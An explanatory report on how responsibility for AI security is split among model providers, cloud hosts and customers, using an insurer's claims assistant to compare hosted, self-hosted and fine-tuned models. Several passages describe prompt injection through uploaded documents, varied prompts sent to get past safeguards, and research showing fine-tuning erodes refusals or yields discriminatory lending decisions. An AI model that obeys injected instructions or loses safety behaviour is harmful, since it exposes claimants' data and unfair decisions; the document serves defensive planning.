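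The Cloud Security Alliance assigns input validation to four roles and exempts the AI customer by default. The software firm would therefore have this duty as an application provider, but the insurer would not unless it also helped build the chatbot. All four roles have the same six general instructions, on matters such as documentation, staff training and an annual review, and each has a short statement of its scope. The model provider's scope includes training data, inputs to the model and API requests. The overlap between roles could provide several layers of protection, but each company could also write its policy on the assumption that another checks uploaded documents.

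CoSAI's component table is more definite. It makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the organisation using the system responsible for it, with everyone else in support. However, CoSAI's example of a chatbot leak gives input validation to the application developer. In the insurer's case, the table would make the insurer do the filtering and the model provider accountable for it, while the software firm that wrote the application would only help. This is awkward because the firm's software receives the document before the model does.

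ETSI requires Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to check inputs when they design the model, according to what each of them can access. No one has to check inputs they can't access, but the companies have to work out who can access what. A separate, firmer provision requires a Developer that offers an API to protect against attacks that come through it. ETSI's example is limiting how often someone can query the model.

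The matrices disagree most about finished products. Manral gave the subscriber much of the prompt filtering, while CoSAI gives the provider the safety systems and Microsoft builds them into products such as Security Copilot. Part of the disagreement may be about different filters. A provider can block attacks on its model, but it doesn't know which of a subscriber's documents are confidential. The subscriber can stop employees from pasting those documents into the product. CoSAI also makes the organisation accountable for monitoring how its staff use outside AI tools.

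"Input filtering" is therefore too broad for a single row, since it includes blocking attacks at the model's API, checking the text that an application assembles, and stopping staff from sending confidential data. Giving each job its own row removes much of the conflict, though CoSAI and Microsoft would probably still disagree about who is accountable for checking the assembled text.

### Who keeps track of a model's origins?

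There is more agreement on who should record the provenance of training data. CoSAI expects the model provider to verify the sources and licences of its training data and to track each dataset through to the finished model. ETSI requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from. They need these records because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and must then check whether it was in their datasets. The standard recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and when the Developer collected the data.

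In Manral's matrix, duties depend on how the model is deployed. The provider of a hosted model is responsible for securing the model and its training data. A company that trains and hosts its own version must choose a model with a suitable history and check where the training data came from.

Recording an origin only helps if someone checks it. ETSI requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. CoSAI expects the model provider to digitally sign the model, and whoever runs the model to check its integrity when loading it.

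The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a signature check whenever a model changes hands or is loaded from storage, and assigns this to the same four roles as input validation. The check makes sense for any company that handles the model file, but a software firm using a hosted API receives only the model's answers and has no file to check. The matrix doesn't distinguish between deployment types, so the firm has to work out that this part of the control doesn't apply. The firm still depends on the company running the model to do the check, and would need some proof from that company.

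The matrices also differ on open models. The Alliance's control for assessing the risks of open models applies to orchestrated service providers, application providers and AI customers, but the guidance marks it "not applicable" for model providers. ETSI notes that some of its provisions for Developers fit open-source models less well. It requires a System Operator that chooses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed, and to share the justification with its End-users. CoSAI keeps the model provider accountable for provenance, which is reasonable for a large company such as Meta but much less useful when an anonymous person uploaded the model to a public website, because the customer has nobody to hold accountable.

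Microsoft and AWS offer little guidance on checking where training data came from or whether it was poisoned. Microsoft's written guidance lists training data among the things that the platform layer must protect, but doesn't cover checking its origin. AWS tells customers in Scopes 3 and 4 to read the legal terms of both the service provider and the model provider, which it rarely treats as separate parties. However, those terms don't show whether training data was poisoned.

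### Who wrote the schemes, and what they stand to gain

Microsoft and AWS have the most direct interest in how duties are divided, since both sell the services they describe. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products like Copilot, both for their first AI project and for later ones, and to build their own applications only when those products don't meet their needs. Customers who follow this advice have less to secure and buy more from Microsoft.

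Microsoft and AWS can also profit from the duties that stay with the customer. Microsoft suggests its Azure AI Content Safety service to customers who need a filter for their own applications, and AWS suggests Bedrock Guardrails. These may be good products, but customers could meet the same duty with another company's filter.

CoSAI's interests are harder to identify because so many companies took part. Its contributors and reviewers include people from Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, Cisco, Intel and Dell, all of which sell technology. The three lead authors list no employer of that size. CoSAI lists faster sales and lower support costs among the benefits for vendors. The original proposal warned that defining responsibilities could cause disputes over ownership.

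Even so, the framework's component tables give model providers such as Google and Anthropic substantial duties, making them accountable for content filtering, model safety and even fine-tuning. But accepting these duties exposes them to little added risk, because the framework leaves penalties to contracts and the law.

The Cloud Security Alliance has less reason to favour one supplier over another, but it runs a certification programme, STAR for AI, based on its matrix. A long list of controls that auditors can check suits that programme, but may be less useful to a small company, where someone has to read all 247 controls to find the ones that matter.

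The individual authors have a weaker commercial interest in how duties are divided. Privette founded Return on Security, a cybersecurity publication, and lets anyone copy and change his grid. When Manral wrote his proposal, he was chief executive of a company called Precize and a fellow of the Alliance. ETSI's standard developed from government guidance, and its roles apply to any company that builds or runs AI.

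No bank, hospital or other large buyer of AI published any of the seven schemes. Buyers might have listed different duties. Provenance, for example, matters most to a company that has to trust someone else's model, but the two cloud vendors' guidance barely covers it.

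## Which duties move when a customer goes from a hosted API to a self-hosted model?

A buyer can draw up a grid for its own system. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has its own developers build a claims assistant for its staff. When a claims handler asks about a claim, the software retrieves the claimant's policy, letters and medical reports, and a model drafts an answer. In the first version, the insurer uses Claude through Anthropic's API.

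Later the insurer switches to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't offer this model through its own API, so the insurer runs it on servers it rents from AWS. It also has to install serving software, which loads the model's weights and answers requests. It chooses vLLM, which is free and open source.

| Duty | Hosted API | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Anthropic | AWS |
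| Network | Anthropic protects the entrance to its API. The insurer protects its own application. | AWS runs the physical network. The insurer sets up the firewall around the model. |
| Model weights | Anthropic | Insurer |
| Serving software | Anthropic | Insurer |
| Model behaviour | Anthropic trains the model and can correct it. The insurer tests it on claims. | The insurer tests the model and works around its faults. Nobody has to correct it. |
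| Input and output filtering | Anthropic blocks general misuse. The insurer adds filters for claims. | Insurer |
| Identity and access | Insurer | Insurer |
| Customer data | The insurer decides what the model may read. Anthropic protects any copies it keeps. | Insurer |
| Logging | The insurer records who asked what. Anthropic records requests to the model. | Insurer |
| Updates and flaw reports | Anthropic patches its servers and replaces old models. The insurer updates its application. | AWS patches the underlying machines. The insurer patches everything else. |
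| Incident response | The insurer leads. Anthropic investigates its own service. | The insurer leads. AWS investigates its own machines. |

### Duties that stay with the insurer

With either a hosted API or a self-hosted model, the insurer decides who may use the assistant and which records each person may see, because only the insurer knows that one handler works on car accidents and another on injuries.

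The model can't enforce these limits, so the database has to. According to AWS's *Securing generative AI*, the application should send the user's identity with every request for data, so that the database returns only what that user may see. A handler from the car team might type "pretend I work on injury claims". The model may comply, but the database checks the handler's login and returns no medical reports.

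AWS gives similar advice about fraud scores, which many insurers keep on their claimants. Removing the score before the record reaches the model is safer than instructing the model never to reveal it. AWS tells designers to assume that prompt injection can succeed and that the user can then read everything in the model's input. None of these measures depends on where the model runs, so the developers can keep most of them unchanged.

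The insurer also has to sort its records by sensitivity in both versions. With the hosted API, it must then decide which records may leave the company, because each request sends claimants' details outside. Oracle A-Team describes a common mistake in which companies clean their stored reference documents but forget about the personal data that retrieval sends to the model with every live request.

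### Duties that move to the insurer

Responsibility for the hardware passes from Anthropic to AWS without ever reaching the insurer. The weights and the serving software are different.

With the hosted API, the insurer never has a copy of Claude's weights, so it can't lose or damage them. With gpt-oss, the insurer downloads the files and has to check that they come from OpenAI, that nobody has altered them and that they contain no known vulnerabilities. AWS assigns these checks to whoever hosts the model. Theft is a minor worry for the insurer, since a thief could download gpt-oss for free, though a version fine-tuned on real claims would need more protection. Tampering is more serious, because someone who replaced the file could change the assistant's answers on every claim.

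Securing the serving software is probably the insurer's largest new job. The insurer can set vLLM to require a secret key from every caller, but vLLM's developers warn that the key protects only some of the server's addresses and that many other sensitive ones can be reached without it. The insurer therefore has to set up a firewall that blocks every outside connection except those to the port its application uses.

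NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a bug that let callers use vLLM without the key. It affected versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, and anyone running one of them has to upgrade.

Sometimes the customer has no upgrade to install. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix a flaw in an older engine that was already off by default. The flaw affected only models spread over several machines, and fixing it would have required large changes to the code. The maintainers advised users who run models this way to make sure their network was secure.

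The insurer would also have to patch its model server quickly. Sysdig, a security company, has repeatedly seen attackers exploit critical flaws in AI serving software within hours of the public warning, even in programs with few users. In one case an attacker used a flaw in LMDeploy, a less popular alternative to vLLM, to make the model server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. The insurer's model server would probably be close to its claims database on the network, and a team that installs patches once a month could leave the server exposed for weeks. With the hosted API, Anthropic has to patch its own servers, and the insurer may never hear about it.

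### Duties that the companies divide differently

Anthropic checks requests to Claude with automated filters. AWS notes that customers usually can't change a model provider's filters, and gives the example of a health application that needs to use anatomical words that its provider blocks. A tool that summarises injury claims could have the same problem.

The gpt-oss model refuses some requests because of its training, but it comes without the filters that surround a hosted model. The *gpt-oss model card* warns that some businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes one possible tool, an open-weight model that checks content against a written policy. The insurer could write a policy that permits medical terms, but would then have to test the filter and correct its mistakes.

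Logging duties change in a similar way. With the hosted API, the insurer can record which handler asked a question and which records the software retrieved. Anthropic has the text the application sends and the answer Claude returns. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic normally deletes both within 30 days, and some customers have agreements under which it stores nothing.

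The rules are stricter for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2, and requires at least 30 days' storage on every platform, with temporary exemptions for some businesses. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic requires this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it.

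When the insurer runs the model itself, no model provider stores its prompts, but the insurer also loses the provider's monitoring for attacks. It has to notice for itself if a stolen account starts sending hundreds of strange requests at night. Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed some problems, such as a handler reading a neighbour's medical file, because those requests look like ordinary claims work.

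The power to withdraw a model also moves from the provider to the customer. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and requests to that model began to fail on 30 November. An insurer that relied on it had two months to test a replacement on its own claims.

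Nobody can withdraw gpt-oss from a company that already has the weights. The insurer could keep the same version for years, which would help if it later had to explain why the assistant gave a particular answer. But any weakness researchers discover stays in that version. OpenAI is also unlikely to know who has downloaded the model, so the insurer has to watch for reports of new weaknesses itself.

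In both versions, if claimants' records leak, the insurer has to stop the assistant and tell the people affected. With the hosted API, it needs Anthropic's help to investigate what happened inside the model service. With its own server, it can disconnect the machine, preserve the evidence and examine everything above the hardware, if it has people who know how.

An incident can also cut off access to a hosted API. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow Anthropic to suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service or that a customer's user has broken the rules. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. The insurer's response plan should therefore include a way to handle claims without the assistant.

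### The same model from two sellers

The insurer could also buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A grid with a single column for hosted APIs does not distinguish between the two purchases, although several duties belong to a different company in each.

| Question | Claude from Anthropic | Claude through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | Anthropic | AWS |
| Whose terms apply? | Anthropic's | Anthropic's and AWS's |
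| Who holds any stored prompts? | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who decides whether a Claude customer can avoid required storage? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who sets the retirement date? | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who can suspend access? | Anthropic | Either company |

AWS's *Data protection* says that a model provider such as Anthropic delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only AWS's Bedrock team controls. The provider can't enter those accounts, so it can't see the logs, prompts or answers.

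The insurer still has an agreement with both AWS and Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and anyone who uses Claude on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's terms as well as AWS's. But under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for Bedrock itself and does not have to repair it if it breaks down.

The insurer's prompts and answers may still be stored if it buys through AWS. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that automated checks flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic requires this review for access to the models, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The insurer's requests to these models fail until it changes a setting to permit the review.

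Anthropic's and AWS's documents don't always match. A copy of Anthropic's service terms archived in July 2026 provides for Anthropic to process data about the use of its most capable models on cloud platforms. AWS's documentation from that autumn states that AWS does not share this data with model providers, and describes the setting that once permitted sharing as "legacy". The terms may have changed between the two dates, so the insurer's lawyers would need to read the current version of both documents.

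Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 23 August as the model's retirement date there. On Bedrock, AWS gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days' notice for others.

Product names can also mislead. AWS customers can buy Claude through Bedrock or through Claude Platform on AWS, which sounds like a similar service. But Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and handles the stored data, so an insurer that chose it to keep prompts away from the model provider would be sending them to that provider.

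### What the maker of a self-hosted model owes

OpenAI trained gpt-oss and shaped how it responds to requests, and the insurer inherits those choices. Suppose the assistant follows instructions hidden in repair invoices. With the hosted API, the insurer could report the fault to Anthropic, which controls Claude's weights and could correct it in a later version. OpenAI might also improve a future open model, but it has no duty to do so. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that offers the model as is and disclaims most liability. OpenAI also points out that it can't add protections to a model it has already released, or take the model back from people who misuse it.

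AWS doesn't have to repair the model either. Oracle A-Team notes that a cloud company generally isn't responsible for security flaws in a model that a customer chooses to run on its servers.

CoSAI's framework is unclear about who is responsible for a model's safety when the customer runs it on rented machines. In one table, the model provider is still responsible for the model's built-in safety prompts. In another, the customer is responsible for the model's safety, and the provider's duties vary by the source of the model. The second table is more accurate for gpt-oss, and someone who read only the first could expect help that nobody has promised.

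The contract for a hosted API doesn't promise much more. Anthropic provides Claude "as is" and, for most claims, limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An insurer that pays $5,000 a month could recover at most $60,000 on such a claim, even if a leak cost it millions. But the insurer does have a contract with a provider that wants to keep its business.

As an option between the two versions, the insurer could use Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Bedrock. AWS sells and runs these models itself, and the customer accepts the model's licence along with AWS's terms. The insurer would not have to maintain serving software, but Alibaba would still have no duty to correct the model for the insurer.

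### What the finished grid shows

In the first grid, the insurer appears in eight of the eleven rows when it uses the hosted API and in ten when it runs the model itself. The number of rows in which it works alone rises more sharply, from one to seven.

Some rows also take far more work than others. Checking the weights might take an afternoon per new version, while maintaining the serving software requires someone who can respond whenever a serious flaw becomes public, including at weekends.

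Nobody is responsible for correcting the self-hosted model's behaviour, and the insurer can't solve this by writing a name in the matrix. But it can decide in advance what to do about a serious fault, such as switching to another model or cutting off the assistant's access to medical reports.

Both columns also omit the duty to read the logs. The logging row covers only recording what handlers do. The insurer should add a row for reading these records and assign it to a named team.

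The cells that name two parties also suggest what to ask a vendor before signing a contract:

- Who will store our prompts, for how long, and who may read them?
- Which of your filters can we change, and will you warn us before you change them yourselves?
- How much notice will we get before you retire the model on the platform we use?
- Who will tell us about a newly discovered weakness in the model?
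- Where will you send a warning before you suspend our account?

The last question matters because AWS emails questions about suspected misuse to the address on the customer's account, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to a developer who has left, the insurer could miss the message and lose its assistant.

CoSAI also lists documents that a customer should request. A model provider should supply a description of its training data and the results of tests in which experts attacked the model. A platform provider should supply an independent security audit and commit to response times for incidents. For gpt-oss, the insurer can read what OpenAI has published, but it has no vendor to ask for the rest.

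### Should a company start with a finished product?

Microsoft advises customers to "configure before customize", starting with finished products because these leave them the least to design, operate and secure. With Copilot, for example, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins and safety systems. The insurer would mainly have to manage its users, their access and its data. Microsoft recommends building custom models only to companies with deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI.

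The claims assistant example largely supports this advice. Attackers can exploit a flaw in serving software within hours, and a small security team can't watch for such flaws day and night. An insurer without enough staff would get more control by running its own model, but would probably be less secure.

CoSAI warns that finished products give customers limited visibility into the model, make them dependent on the provider's safety systems and make it difficult to change vendors. AWS adds that customers can't build their own controls into a finished product and have to judge the vendor's controls from design documents and audit reports. If a finished claims tool showed a handler the wrong person's records, the insurer might not be able to see what text had reached the model, so it would struggle to tell whether it had set a permission wrongly or the product was faulty.

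The vendor can also change its terms. Businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store none of their prompts had to give that up in June 2026 if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic later announced a system that lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. A customer that can't easily change vendors has to accept the terms in the meantime.

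Microsoft's advice doesn't quite fit the insurer's second version, because running gpt-oss unchanged isn't custom model building. Running it requires much more skill with servers than with data science, so a company with excellent data scientists could still be unable to keep vLLM secure.

An insurer that wants more control should therefore start with the row it wants to change, since many problems have a cheaper remedy than self-hosting. If it objects to stored prompts, it could use Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, for which AWS stores nothing. If two months is too short to test a replacement model, it could look for a platform that gives longer notice. A hosted open-weight model with the insurer's own filter might solve the problem with medical terms. But if claimants' records must stay on servers the insurer controls, none of these would be enough, and the insurer would have to hire people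 to run the model.

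## Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

Both versions of the insurer's claims assistant might write differently from the company's handlers. To change that, the insurer could fine-tune a model on several thousand past claims and the summaries that experienced handlers wrote for them.

A customer can have a model fine-tuned in two ways. Some model providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads its examples, the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, and the customer uses the tuned model through an API. Alternatively, the customer can download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, train it on rented machines and keep the tuned weights itself.

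Each way of fine-tuning needs its own column in the insurer's grid. Most duties are the same as for the hosted API and the self-hosted model, so the table below lists only those that fine-tuning adds or changes.

| Duty | Tuned on the provider's service | Tuned from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The insurer chooses and cleans it. The provider may screen it. | Insurer |
| Training run | The provider runs it. The insurer chooses a few settings. | Insurer |
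| Tuned weights | Provider | Insurer |
| Safety tests after tuning | The provider can test for general misuse. The insurer tests on claims. | Insurer |
| Repair of lost safety behaviour | The insurer can change its data and tune again. Only the provider can alter the weights directly. | Insurer |
| Removal of a person's data | The insurer removes it from the examples and orders a new training run. The provider deletes the old version. | Insurer |

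The duties in the right-hand column take a lot of work, but it is clear who holds them. Duties in the middle column, for fine-tuned models, are the hardest in the grid to assign, because the model's behaviour comes partly from the provider's original training and partly from the insurer's data. The provider doesn't know which requests a claims assistant should refuse, and the insurer can't inspect the weights. If the assistant starts helping with requests that the original model refused, each company can plausibly blame the other.

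### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Model providers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model after fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on newer models for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many they fulfilled. Both models fulfilled substantially more after tuning on either collection. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the order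 of the training examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case among five training runs that differed only in their seed, one tuned Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of data in *SafeTune*. They fine-tuned four models for one pass on each dataset and measured the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over seven tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the change in percentage points.

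| Model | Refusals before tuning | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Responsibility is hard to assign to one party because the loss of refusals depends as much on the provider's model as on the customer's data. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost none of its refusals when fine-tuned on maths problems but more than a quarter when fine-tuned on legal texts. Training on code barely changed refusals in Qwen3-4B but nearly eliminated them in Llama-3.2-3B. Neither a customer such as an insurer, looking only at its data, nor a provider, looking only at its model, can predict the effect.

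Medical data is the closest match to the insurer's injury claims. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test using Japanese medical conversations, compared two Qwen3 models with versions tuned for medicine. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also found that a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure in the study. Medical tuning doesn't always reduce safety, though. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models were less safe than the models they were built on, but a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

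Researchers only partly understand why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) reports that tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but were more likely than before to comply with the harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process itself reduces safety by tuning a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. The model stayed much safer than when it was tuned on the original answers, which suggests that new content, or its format, is the main cause.

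A provider could screen what customers upload, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken safety tend to pass the filters because they look for harmful content. A set of ordinary claim summaries would probably pass too.

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while gpt-oss-120b has well over 100 billion. Its size may not protect it, since the larger model in *JMedEthicBench* lost more than the smaller one. The experiments also mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests, so the insurer would have to test separately whether a tuned model is more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a repair invoice.

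People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safety behaviour, so a company that lets staff tune models should control who may do it.

### Does the provider's service prevent the problem?

Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two collections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after tuning. They found a reference to a safety evaluation in the training log and concluded that OpenAI had built protections into the service. Two years earlier, Qi and colleagues had found the opposite effect with an older OpenAI model, so OpenAI may have improved its service since then.

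The best available argument for giving the provider some of the duty is that a provider that runs the training can check every tuned model before releasing it, with far less effort than each customer would need. However, the customer can't see what the check covers, and the provider could change it without notice. A good result for one model in 2025 also doesn't establish what other services do now.

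Customers may also have trouble running their own tests. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because some of the 440 test requests asked for it. The researchers couldn't resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped those requests. An insurer that plans to send a hosted model hundreds of harmful requests should get the provider's written permission first, or it could lose access to the assistant.

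General tests aren't enough in any case. Seth and colleagues describe an assistant for credit decisions that they tuned on 1,035 loan decisions.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, general tests | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Requests to break fair-lending rules refused | 8.3% | 0% |
| Answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion | 66.7% | 95.8% |
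| Quality of decisions (score) | 0.341 | 0.524 |

The original model was already poor at fair lending, and tuning made it worse. But a team that looked only at the general tests and the quality score would have seen a small loss of safety and a much better assistant. Only someone who knew the lending rules would have thought to run the fair-lending test. The insurer would need a similar test for its own work, such as one that asks the model to reject a claim because of the claimant's ethnicity, and a model provider is unlikely to write it.

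### Who can repair a tuned model?

Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the resulting damage. This is true when the developer has downloaded the weights. Their software library includes methods that patch the finished weights in seconds, repeat the tuning with extra constraints, train the model against harmful answers, or adjust its internal calculations while it runs.

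Some of these methods work well. Llama-3.1-8B refused 52% of harmful requests after tuning for legal work, and 94% when researchers repeated the tuning with constraints. The constrained version also scored better on a law exam. Another repair method reduced a model's score on a maths test to zero, so whoever makes the repair has to check that the model is still useful. A high refusal rate can also be a problem if the assistant starts refusing ordinary questions about injuries. In the lending example, the repaired model refused more harmful requests than the original, but still justified 83% of its decisions by citing protected traits.

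All of these methods need access to the weights, the training software or the model's internal calculations. A customer of a fine-tuning service generally has none of these. It can change its training examples and pay for another run, add guardrails around the model, or go back to the untuned version. Making the customer responsible for repairing the weights would break the rule that each duty must go to a party that can carry it out.

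### How the published schemes assign the duty

The fine-tuning row in one of CoSAI's component tables makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible, with everyone else in support. This is partly right for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can answer for the training run and a general safety check, but not for the quality of claims files it has never seen. For downloaded weights, the entry makes little sense, because it would make OpenAI accountable for a training run it doesn't know about and can't stop.

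CoSAI's definitions point to a different answer. They class companies that tune models as model providers, including those that "significantly modify existing models for distribution", and limit application developers to light changes such as prompts and retrieval. On this reading, the insurer becomes a model provider when it tunes gpt-oss, and is both accountable and responsible. CoSAI's description of self-hosting supports this because it gives the customer full accountability for the model's behaviour. But the insurer doesn't distribute its model, and CoSAI doesn't define a significant modification. Readers could therefore name different companies depending on whether they use the row or the definition.

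The Cloud Security Alliance leaves a similar gap. It describes a model provider as one that "develops, trains, and distributes foundational or fine-tuned AI models". A software firm that tunes a model and sells it to insurers clearly fits, but an insurer that tunes one for its own staff may not, since the definition includes distribution. Under the ETSI standard, both the insurer and the model's original maker would clearly be Developers.

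AWS gives more practical advice, though it covers data rather than behaviour. It recommends giving a tuned model the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train it, and letting only people cleared for that data use the model. This is because a model's answers can draw on any of its training data, whoever is asking. If the insurer trained the assistant on medical reports, the car accident team could no longer use it under this advice, because it could reveal information from reports that the database blocks them from seeing.

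AWS therefore advises keeping personal data out of the training examples and supplying it through retrieval when someone asks a question. This also makes deletion easier. If a claimant has the right to have their data erased, the only fully effective way to remove it from a model is to delete it from the examples and train a new version. The insurer would have to retrain for each request, or batch requests and explain the delay. If it used a fine-tuning service, the provider would also have to delete the old version, so the contract should require this.

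None of these schemes deals properly with models that a third party has tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes such models as a supply-chain risk, because organisations can take them from public websites without repeating the original safety training. If the insurer downloads a version of Llama that a stranger tuned on medical texts, Meta didn't make the change and the stranger hasn't promised anything, so the insurer has to test the model as if it had done the tuning itself.

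### When does EU law treat the customer as a provider?

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who must comply after another company fine-tunes such a model.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on 18 July 2025 under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of a significant difference is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

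Under the guidelines, customers that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

The size of a typical fine-tuning job can be worked out with a common rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Training performs roughly 6 calculations per parameter for each token. Suppose a provider trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and an insurer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 claims of 1,000 tokens each.

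- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations
- Fine-tuning as a share of the original: 10 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.00000067

The insurer has used less than a millionth of the original compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so the fraction would be the same for a much larger model trained on the same number of tokens. To reach a third of the original compute, the insurer would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion claims. Even the lower fallback figure would require about 700 billion tokens for this model.

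In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects companies that modify models to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Its guidelines describe the criterion as mainly meant for the future. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The July 2025 text is probably still current, though the sources conflict. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, so the July 2026 date may be a misprint. A company near the threshold should check for a later version.

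Fine-tuning services also raise the question of who modified the model. The Commission would decide this case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the provider did. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. So an insurer that tunes a model through a service might not become a provider, even above the compute threshold.

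### Why the legal line can't fill the cell

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the data and the model, but the threshold is based on the amount of training. For example, Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals after a single pass through a set of programming examples. In theory, a small change could still qualify, because a third of the compute is only an indicator of a significant change. But an insurer that tunes a model on 10,000 claims can safely assume that these guidelines won't make it a provider and so won't require it to retest the model.

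The Commission sets a high threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider, which is reasonable given the duties that follow. For most models, the new provider has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce those risks. A much lower threshold would make thousands of small companies write documents, but few of them would have to check whether their model still refuses harmful requests.

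*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists other options for lawmakers. They could require the original developer to block fine-tuning that uses more than a certain amount of compute, but this would miss small changes for the same reason. A more promising option is to require the developer to tell customers how much modification its safety measures are likely to withstand. Seth and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard to state as a single number, but the developer could at least publish how its model behaved after tuning on common kinds of data. That would also help customers of open-weight models, whose makers can't supervise what happens after the download.

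Until a law requires this, the customer has to put the duty in its own matrix and contracts. For a fine-tuning service, the insurer could split CoSAI's single row into three rows. The provider would be accountable for running a general safety check after every training run and giving the insurer the results. The insurer would be accountable for its training data and for tests based on its own rules. For downloaded weights, the insurer would be accountable for all three rows.

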